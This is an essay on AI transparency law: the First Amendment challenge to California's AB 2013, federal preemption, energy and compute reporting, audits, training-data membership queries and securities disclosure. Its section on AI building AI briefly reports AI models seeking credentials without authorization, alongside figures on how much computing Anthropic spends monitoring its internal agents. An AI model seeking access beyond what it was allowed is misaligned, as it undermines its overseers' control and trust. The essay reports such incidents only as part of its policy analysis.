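*Zauderer* concerned a lawyer's advertisement that failed to tell clients they might owe costs if they lost. xAI argues that the relaxed test applies only to misleading advertising, and that a summary of training data is not commercial speech because it does not propose a sale. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has applied *Zauderer* more widely, including to product information. It compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label, and notes that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they argued that the data was a trade secret.

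The same court has tended to allow laws that require companies to disclose facts and to block laws that make them state opinions on disputed subjects. In 2025 it upheld Oregon's drug-pricing law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled certain controversial content. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a duty to assess how a service might expose children to harm. Perault notes that the court applied the First Amendment in *NetChoice* even though the reports would have gone only to the government, so confidential filing does not avoid a First Amendment objection.

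On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit divided California's climate laws in a similar way. It allowed the state to require companies to report their direct emissions, but found that the requirement to report on climate-related financial risk is probably unconstitutional, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). At the January hearing, one judge had asked how a company could describe the resilience of its strategy without making judgments about climate risk, as Mondaq's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* reports. The court also found the rule on "Scope 3" emissions, those of a company's suppliers and customers, probably unconstitutional, so a disclosure requirement may be unconstitutional even when it asks for figures.

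By analogy, requiring a developer to disclose its own metered electricity use or the size of its dataset should be fairly safe. An energy total that included what customers use when they run the model on other companies' computers would look more like Scope 3. AB 2013 also requires developers to explain how their data serves the system's purpose and why they cleaned it, and xAI has focused on those two items.

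Safety frameworks are harder to classify. A developer has to make a judgment on the disputed question of what counts as a dangerous ability, and Perault argues that laws requiring speculation about future risks are open to the same challenge. But the court said in *X Corp.* that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech, while its opinions about those policies are different, and much of SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow their own policies. A law that made developers explain why they chose their data would answer Orr's criticism of current summaries, but it would probably be more open to challenge than requirements for those summaries or for safety frameworks.

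### What the ruling could change

The appeals judges heard xAI's case on November 18. They seemed skeptical of the company and cited the drug-pricing and climate rulings (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court had not ruled by November 28, and judges' questions are only a rough guide to their votes.

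If California wins under the relaxed test, states will be able to require more factual detail, perhaps including a European-style list of domains. If it wins under the intermediate test, AB 2013 survives for now, but states will need better evidence for each new requirement. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that even this test would give companies stronger grounds to sue and delay laws.

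xAI could also win narrowly. If the court objected only to vague terms or lost trade secrets, California could define the terms and allow redactions. A broad ruling for strict scrutiny would be much more damaging. It could threaten SB 53 directly and encourage challenges to the safety laws in New York and Illinois, although other appeals courts cover those states and could disagree. The European duty to publish would not change, so developers selling there would still owe a summary.

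The Supreme Court might also change the test. In June 2026 it asked the federal government whether it should hear the drug industry's challenge to the Oregon law (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). If the Court takes the case, it could undo the precedent on which California relies most. Older Ninth Circuit rulings also support California, but a broad decision could override them too.

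### When publication helps companies coordinate

In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies actually charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions. It hoped this would strengthen competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that average prices for the reported grades rose by 15% to 20% within a year. They concluded that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise.

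Secret discounts probably explain it better. A supplier that quietly offers a lower price can win a customer before its rivals notice. Once everyone can see the discount, rivals match it, so it wins little business and suppliers have less reason to offer one.

A few large companies account for most of the frontier AI market, which makes this kind of coordination easier, but their products differ more than concrete does and change quickly, which makes it harder. Developers already publish standard prices for access to their models, so the main risk would come from recent company-level data on discounts to large customers and on planned purchases of chips and computing capacity. If each developer knew how much capacity its rivals were about to add, all of them could add less and keep prices up.

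Coordination could also hurt the people who sell to developers. If a law made each developer disclose what it pays publishers for data or workers for labeling it, no developer would need to offer much more than the others. Publishers and workers would also learn what to ask for, so they could end up better or worse off overall. Neither AB 2013 nor the European template requires developers to disclose these prices.

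The disclosures that matter most to outsiders generally carry less risk. Rivals cannot learn what a company will charge next month from a list of websites it crawled last year or a past energy total. Planners do need to know about future data centers, and those plans are sensitive, but a government agency could collect them from each company and publish regional totals.

### Does weak disclosure crowd out stronger rules?

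Other critics have the opposite fear, that disclosure mandates require too little of companies. A legislature that passes a transparency law can claim to have dealt with AI, and companies can point to their documents as proof that they act responsibly. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar pattern in American workplaces, which she called symbolic compliance. Employers responded to vague anti-discrimination laws by creating policies and offices, and courts came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment whether or not they worked.

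Colorado may be an example of a state adopting disclosure because it is a weaker rule. xAI and the Justice Department sued over its 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced the act with a law based on notices before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The state did replace testing with notices, but the lawsuits may have influenced that choice more than the appeal of a weaker rule.

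Supporters of disclosure reply that it gives lawmakers the evidence they need for stronger rules. The safety laws fit this view better. California required developers to publish frameworks in 2025, and Illinois added yearly outside audits in July 2026. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would go further by requiring audits every six months and setting penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's. The Illinois law and the federal draft both came before the July attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot explain them.

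The sequence shows that further laws can follow a disclosure law, but not that the published documents persuaded anyone. The documents can persuade only if they contain useful information. A later legislature could learn from an auditor's list of broken promises, but would learn little from a statement that training data "may include" copyrighted work.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

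A weak disclosure law does the most damage when it also forbids stronger ones. Under the US Constitution, a federal statute can preempt, or override, state law. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI laws.

In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws. EPIC disputes that the president or the commission has the power to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration has to win in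 court or persuade Congress to act.

The White House told Congress in March 2026 that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", though they could keep general laws on fraud and child protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). On a plain reading, the proposal would end both AB 2013 and SB 53.

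Congress's leading bill, the FRONTIER Act from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, but AB 2013 seems to fall outside them. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began to rework the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

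At a Washington panel on December 1, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued that conflicting state rules cost small businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to pass a national law matching the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

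Trahan's approach would set a national minimum and keep stricter state laws, but someone would have to decide which laws are stricter. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is clearly stricter than California's. A law that requires more public detail is harder to rank against one that requires a confidential audit.

The new majorities take office in January 2027 with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House, but they need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Both are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place would probably need the support of a president who has spent a year trying to remove those laws.

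## Which gaps would need more than a duty to publish?

Even a disclosure law that survives the courts and Congress can leave information gaps open. Publishing works best for facts that have an agreed measure and that outsiders can check, and most of the topics on which developers disclose least don't meet both conditions. Some gaps need only a modest remedy. A question about AI in a federal survey of data centers would probably help electricity planners more than any statement on a developer's website. The illustrator needs a stronger remedy, because someone has to search the training data for her drawings.

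### What current law leaves out

California's SB 53 uses computing power as a threshold, and the EU's AI Act makes developers record computing power and energy use for officials, but developers don't have to publish either figure. Neither law requires developers to report what a model cost to build or how much water its training used. The European and state AI laws also don't expressly require developers to publish how much people use a model, how it affects jobs or schools, what data workers earn, or how many test questions were in the training data.

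Wan and colleagues suggest that governments consider intervening on such topics, but they propose no particular measure. In their conclusion, they write only that they look forward to working with policymakers. When they discuss policy, they make forecasts, including that the EU's duty to summarize training data will raise scores in later editions of the Index. That is likely, partly because they aligned the 2025 indicators with the categories in the EU's template. A company that fills in the template should therefore gain points, even if the illustrator learns nothing from it.

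The previous edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025), was no more specific. It found lasting secrecy about copyright status, access to data, data labor and downstream effects, and suggested that policymakers consider intervening where transparency had not improved.

Five measures go further than a general duty to publish. In rough order of strength, a government could:

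1. define a standard metric and make companies publish it;
2. collect figures confidentially and publish totals;
3. require independent audits;
4. give rightsholders or researchers access to the data;
5. make a model's release, or its sale to the government, depend on disclosure.

### A standard metric

A regulator can define a figure and specify how to calculate it, so that people can compare companies. For example, a standard measure of the overlap between training and test data would help the hospital choosing a vendor.

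Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 medical test questions correctly and its developer advertises a score of 80%. Its training data turns out to contain 300 of the questions. The model got 285 of those right (95%), but only 515 of the other 700 (74%). A rival model with none of the questions in its training data scores 77%. A hospital comparing the advertised scores would choose the first model, although the rival does better on unseen questions.

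A rule could require developers to publish, with every test result they advertise, the share of test questions found in the training data and the model's score on the remaining questions. This would reveal little about the training data. The rule would have to define what counts as a match, since a search for identical wording misses rephrased questions.

If a developer publishes how much of a benchmark appeared in its training data, only someone with access to that data can check the figure, so an auditor would need that access. Buyers could avoid the problem by testing models on new questions that they keep secret. A group of hospitals could share the cost, though the questions might leak into later training data after the group sends them to a developer's servers.

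The Frontier Model Forum already has a method for calculating training compute. Google told the Index team that it endorses this method but does not publish the results. The obstacle is secrecy, which a better definition would not remove. A regulator could collect the exact number and publish only whether it exceeds a legal threshold.

When a company publishes the components of a figure, outsiders can check whether they are consistent. Meta reported that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million chip-hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts, or about 5.2 gigawatt-hours at full power. Its estimate of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent then implies about 390 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for American electricity. The chip-hours and emissions figures are therefore consistent, but the only evidence for the chip-hours is Meta's own records.

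### From one prompt to a power station

In August 2025 Google reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. An electricity planner needs the total, which also depends on the number of prompts, and Google did not report that number. The calculation below combines Google's figure with assumed numbers.

At 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, a billion prompts a day would use 240 megawatt-hours, an average load of 10 megawatts. The load would be 2 megawatts at 200 million prompts a day and 50 megawatts at 5 billion.

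Multiplying by the median is also the wrong calculation. Half of all prompts use less than the median and half use more, but a total depends on the mean, which a few very long tasks can raise sharply. Suppose 90% of prompts use 0.24 watt-hours, 9% use ten times as much because they involve long documents, and 1% use a hundred times as much because the model works on a task for many minutes. The median is still 0.24, but the mean is:

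0.9 × 0.24 + 0.09 × 2.4 + 0.01 × 24 = 0.672 watt-hours

The total is therefore 2.8 times as high as the median suggests.

Training uses additional electricity. Suppose the final training run took 50 gigawatt-hours that year. Developers also run many experiments. IBM told the Index team that it spent $2 million on its model's final pretraining run and another $4 million on experiments and later stages of training. If electricity use followed the same ratio, training and experiments together would take 150 gigawatt-hours.

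| What the estimate includes | Electricity per year | Average load |
|---|---|---|
| A billion prompts a day at the median | 88 GWh | 10 MW |
| The same prompts at the mean | 245 GWh | 28 MW |
| Plus the final training run | 295 GWh | 34 MW |
| Plus experiments and other training | 395 GWh | 45 MW |

The final estimate is 4.5 times the first, but it still leaves out images, video, other products, and customers who use the model through a programming interface. The planner also can't tell from it where the electricity is used or how high demand rises at peak times.

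A useful rule would therefore have to require:

- the total electricity used for AI, from meters, by region and by quarter, with the peak load;
- separate figures for training and experiments and for answering users;
- a common boundary that includes idle machines and cooling as well as the chips;
- a single party responsible for reporting each rented computer, so that nobody counts it twice;
- water use for the same sites and periods.

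The rule need not require the number of prompts, but a developer that published both its total energy use for answering users and its mean per prompt would reveal it. Dividing 245 gigawatt-hours by 0.672 watt-hours gives 365 billion prompts a year. A planner needs only the total, while a customer comparing the efficiency of two models needs only the mean. A regulator could publish the mean for each company and the total for each region, which would let the developer keep its number of users secret.

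### Confidential reports with published totals

Statistics agencies already work this way. Companies report individual figures in confidence, and the agency publishes totals. The agency can check the reports against other records, such as a utility's sales to a data center, and penalize companies that report false figures.

A published total conceals a company's figure only if it includes enough other companies. If two companies run all the data centers in a region and the agency publishes a load of 900 megawatts, the one that uses 500 can work out that its rival uses 400. Agencies usually withhold such a total or merge the region with its neighbors. The Energy Information Administration's proposed survey of data centers would have enough filers to make this problem manageable for electricity. Totals would be harder to publish without exposing individual figures for the few companies that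 train the largest models.

Adding a question about AI to that survey may be the simplest way to help planners. Data center operators know their electricity use, and some know which customers rent AI chips. But they often can't tell whether a customer is training a model or serving users, so the developer would have to supply that information.

The same method could cover how much people use AI and for what. Definitions would be the main difficulty. If a user gives an agent one instruction and the agent calls the model 200 times to carry it out, a company could count one use or 200. Counting tokens (word fragments) would avoid this problem but would not show how many people had benefited or what they used the model for.

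Developers cannot report their models' effects on jobs or schools because they don't know them. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a June 2026 draft bill that would direct the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to add questions about AI use to their surveys. Such surveys don't depend on developers' cooperation or honesty. They could show, for example, that companies using AI hire fewer junior staff than others, but they would not prove that AI was the reason, and they would provide little information about any one model.

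Confidential reporting does little for the public if the government publishes nothing. Under an executive order of June 2026, AI companies can choose to let federal officials examine their most advanced models as early as 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration had completed its testing framework by early August but not published it by mid-September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose who took part. The government could publish a yearly count of the models it tested and the kinds of problems it found without exposing anyone's secrets.

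### Independent audits

An auditor is probably needed to establish the conditions of data workers. The Index includes questions for developers about how they pay the people who produce their largest sources of human-made data, where those people are, and what protections they have. Many developers hire through other firms and may not know the answers. Outsiders learn very little from a developer's statement that it expects suppliers to pay fairly.

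A simple average of pay could also be misleading. Suppose a supplier pays 100 specialists $60 an hour and 900 other workers $3 an hour. The average is $8.70, but nine in ten workers earn about a third of that. The share of workers paid less than a recognized local living wage would be a better figure, and it would also keep exact rates from rivals.

An auditor could take a random sample of payroll records, compare them with contracts, and interview workers without their managers present. The audit would have to cover the supplier's subcontractors, because otherwise the supplier could shift its worst-paid work to them. Developers could write a right of inspection into their contracts with suppliers, which would also give them information they now lack.

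The value of an audit depends on the auditor. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let a new under secretary of commerce license independent organizations to assess AI companies. A license that the government can withdraw gives an auditor some reason not to favor the company that pays it. In September, senators were also discussing whether to let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

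Both ideas concern severe risks. An auditor already inside a company to check its safety tests could also recalculate its train-test overlap at modest extra cost, because both tasks use the same records. Checking data workers' conditions would require a separate audit, because the records are mostly elsewhere and the audit would need labor inspectors instead of engineers.

### Access for rightsholders and researchers

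A membership query would answer the illustrator's question. The developer would keep a searchable index of its training data, and the illustrator would submit her sixty drawings to find out which of them were in it. For images, the index would store a digital fingerprint that still matches after someone has resized or slightly cropped a picture. A matching rule that was too strict would miss altered copies, and one that was too loose would report drawings by other people.

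The rule would have to cover the material that remained after filtering, because a picture that a developer collected and then discarded did not train the model. It would also have to prevent abuse. A rival could submit millions of web addresses to map a developer's sources, and a stranger could use queries to find out whether someone had posted on a medical forum. Limiting the number of queries and asking for some proof of ownership would reduce both risks, but would also make more work for the illustrator.

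A developer could leave embarrassing material out of the index, so someone has to check the index against the training data. An auditor could take random items from the training data and look each one up in the index. If the index left out 5% of the data, an auditor who checked 100 items would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding no omissions. If it left out only 1%, that chance would be more than a third, and the auditor would need to check about 300 items to reduce it to 5%. The test works only if the sample comes from the real training data, which the auditor would have to confirm by comparing the stored data with records of the training run.

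Copyright lawsuits are expensive, so developers have a strong reason to oppose membership queries. Most gaps don't require a measure this intrusive, but nothing weaker is likely to work for the illustrator unless the developer trained on a public dataset that she can search herself.

Researchers need a different kind of access, and Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, offers a model. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator for data to study systemic risks, such as effects on elections or public health. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests, discloses who funds the work, can protect the data, and will publish the results free of charge. If so, the regulator orders the platform to provide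 the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it does not have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative.

A similar rule for foundation models could let an economist study anonymized records of how people use a model at work, or let a linguist measure how much of the training data is in a minority language. The linguist could work in a secure room and take away only statistics. Such access would be better than a fixed report for studying effects on society, because nobody knows in advance which questions will matter.

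Others would find the results hard to check without the same access, and approval takes time. The detailed European rules took effect only in October 2025, so there is little experience with them. Article 40 would not help the illustrator either, since she is not a researcher and wants to know about her own work.

### Approval that depends on disclosure

The strongest measure would stop a developer from releasing a model, or selling it to the government, until it had provided the required information. A delay can cost far more than the fines in the state laws. For a company that earns $20 billion a year, delaying a model that would bring in a tenth of that would cost about $38 million a week. A regulator with this power would not have to catch false or missing disclosures afterwards, but it would still need auditors or its own tests to check whether the documents were true.

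Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a milder version in May 2026. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that the group wanted companies to pass a federal review of their models' ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons before they could win government contracts. The review would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. A company that refused the review could still sell to other customers.

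Other proposals let the government block a model only after finding a danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft bill, which it was circulating in October, would require a judge's approval before the government could block a release or use, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to be imminent and involve harm on the scale SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe.

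Under these powers, the government must show that a model is dangerous, so a developer that keeps poor records could be harder to stop than one that documents its problems. If approval depended on disclosure, missing information would count against the developer instead. Anthropic's draft partly addresses the problem by also requiring developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluation.

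The drawbacks of requiring approval are as large as its benefits. Officials could hold up a harmless model over a missing form, or use their power against a company they disliked. Washington already forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that policy should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. Approval would be out of proportion to the harm for energy, use or data labor. It makes more sense for severe risks, where information that arrives after release may come too late.

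### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

The U.S. House bill H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, relies mainly on publication, with some confidential filing. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a year to write disclosure rules, which would apply 90 days later. Democrat Don Beyer introduced it in March 2026 with Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Sara Jacobs. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*, Beyer said it would help users decide whether to trust a model for a given task.

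The bill covers a company that offers a foundation model meeting any one of four tests:

- it performs well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to, for example, security, civil rights or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users, including those who reach it through another company's product;
- people download it more than 10 million times a month;
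- it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

This covers some models that SB 53 leaves out, since a widely used model need not be one of the most expensive to train. But the bill does not require companies to publish their number of users, so outsiders might not know who is covered. The test based on risk is even vaguer. It also seems to be left over from an earlier draft, since a later passage lets the FTC update the test's number of "monthly output instances", but the test contains no such number.

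Companies would have to disclose eight kinds of information:

1. a "sufficiently detailed summary" of data sources, how they collect the data, and what they collect from users while the model is running;
2. the broad size and composition of the training data;
3. how they govern data;
4. the model's purposes, limits, risks, edits and release date, and how they respond to incidents;
5. supported languages;
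6. their efforts to follow federal risk guidance, a similar technical standard, or their own specification of how the model should behave;
7. test performance, and precautions on twelve sensitive subjects, including medicine, weapons, elections and hiring;
8. the computing power used to train and operate the model.

The bill expressly names only one of the gaps that current law leaves, computing power. It omits energy, water, cost, the amount of use, data workers' pay and train-test overlap. The FTC might be able to add some of these, because its rules are supposed to improve transparency about "testing" and "operations", but a company could argue that Congress chose its eight items deliberately.

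The hospital would gain the most, because it would get information about how the model handles medical questions. A software firm whose own model is covered would also have to link to the disclosures for the underlying model. The illustrator would get another summary, worded to match the EU's AI Act, and how much she learned from it would depend on the FTC.

The open-source exemption could remove much of the bill's effect. The bill exempts any "fully open-source model" but does not define the phrase. If it meant any model with downloadable weights, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models would be exempt even though those companies disclose little about their data. The test based on downloads would also be almost pointless, since people mostly download open-weight models. A narrower definition that also required developers to release their code and detailed information about their data would exempt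 only those that had already disclosed most of what the bill requires.

The bill permits redactions for security, public safety and compliance with federal law, but not for trade secrets, which SB 53 protects. The FTC could still keep "sensitive" information it receives off its public website. Companies like xAI would probably challenge the lack of a trade-secret exemption first.

The bill doesn't provide for audits. The FTC would enforce its rules with its usual powers, which include demanding documents, and its usual penalties. These were about $53,000 per violation in 2025, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation, so a year without a required disclosure could cost a company about $19 million. That is well above the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, but far below what a developer might lose in court if it published a detailed list of its data sources.

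The bill contains no clause overriding state law, which is unusual among recent federal proposals. It had not passed by early December 2026 and will lapse when this Congress ends in January. A related Senate proposal, reported in September, would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

### Disclosure to investors

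Securities law already has a reporting system, professional readers and penalties for false statements. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending it to AI, based on the SEC's cybersecurity rule. Public companies would have to report material AI incidents as quickly as they now report cybersecurity incidents, and describe once a year how they manage AI risks. Incidents could include systematic model failures, major outages, or the loss of an outside model a company depends on.

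Strauss and colleagues analyzed 7,856 AI-related filings that companies made between November 2022 and September 2025 to report significant events. Nearly all of the filings concerned business matters such as licensing deals and computing contracts rather than risks. They treat this as a disclosure gap, but companies may also have reported few AI incidents because they had few material ones. They also describe near-exponential growth in securities lawsuits over AI claims, from 7 cases in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025, but that series is too short to show such growth.

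OpenAI and Anthropic were private when Strauss and colleagues wrote, so neither owed the public regular financial reports. They trace this partly to a 2012 law, the JOBS Act. Until then, a large company generally had to register with the SEC and file such reports once it had 500 shareholders of record. The law raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who do not meet the wealth or income tests for "accredited" investors, and stopped counting employees paid in shares. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues want Congress to reverse the law's changes. If a developer listed its shares, the existing rules would apply anyway.

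Securities law covers only "material" facts, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Courts weigh the probability of an event against its size. This standard works well for the cost of building models, which affects whether a developer will ever make a profit, but poorly for other gaps. The developer in the example above used 395 gigawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $32 million at $80 per megawatt-hour, or 0.16% of $20 billion in annual revenue. An investor could reasonably ignore that cost, but a planner whose region hosts the data center would need to account for the electricity. Data workers' pay would likewise be too small to be material unless a scandal threatened the company's sales.

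### How much AI builds AI

Developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. If this greatly speeds up progress, regulators could have less time to react to new dangers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from almost nothing in February. It also said that about 30,000 AI agents were working inside the company at any time, and that 6% to 12% of its computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the task. The same week, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, such as seeking credentials without authorization. OpenAI called its reporting voluntary and noted that the industry has no common standard.

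On October 26, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, notes that it would give Washington a closer view of this work while a federal task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers. The closest requirement in current law is SB 53's, which calls for confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but developers don't have to include how much of the research AI does.

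The figure would be hard to standardize. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it goes from a general instruction to a finished result and a person mainly reviews the work. Suppose another company has 100 tasks. Its models lead 26 that would each take a person an hour, and its staff lead the other 74, which take ten hours each. AI leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the work measured in hours. Anthropic also acknowledged in its September post that it used its own models to rate the tasks.

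A useful rule would specify the unit, the meaning of "lead" and the method of sampling tasks, and would let an auditor re-rate some of the tasks. Companies could report the results confidentially, since details of how a developer organizes its research could help rivals. Fist and colleagues want the government to prepare for a possible slowdown of this research, and would set thresholds at which automated research becomes too risky. Regulators would need a comparable measure to tell whether a company had crossed one.

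### Matching the measure to the gap

The third column of the table describes existing law. The other entries are judgments, including who needs the information.

| Gap | Who needs the information (judgment) | What current law reaches | Weakest measure likely to suffice (judgment) | Main obstacle (judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Regulators deciding which models a law covers | EU: a record for officials. California: a threshold, but no published figure | Confidential report, with publication only of whether the model exceeds the threshold | Secrecy about methods |
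| Cost of building a model | Investors and business customers | General financial reports, for listed companies | Standard breakdown in securities filings | Private companies fall outside the rules |
| Energy and water | Electricity and water planners | EU: an energy record for officials. US: a proposed survey of data centers | Survey that asks about AI, with published regional totals | Separating AI from other computing |
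| Amount and kind of use | Planners, researchers and regulators | No express duty to publish | Confidential reports with published totals | No common unit |
| Effects on society | Legislators, workers and schools | No express duty to publish | Government surveys and access for vetted researchers | Developers do not know the effects, and usage records are private |
| Conditions of data workers | The workers, labor inspectors and customers | No express duty in the AI laws; ordinary labor law still applies | Independent audit that includes subcontractors | Long supply chains across several countries |
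| Train-test overlap | The hospital and other business customers | No express duty to publish | Standard metric that an auditor recalculates | Auditors need the training data |
| Individual works in training data | The illustrator and other rightsholders | No duty to answer about a work; access rights cover personal data | Membership queries, with audits of the index | Copyright liability and the cost of the index |
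| AI's role in developing AI | Regulators of severe risks | California: confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Confidential report with common definitions and sample audits | No agreed measure |
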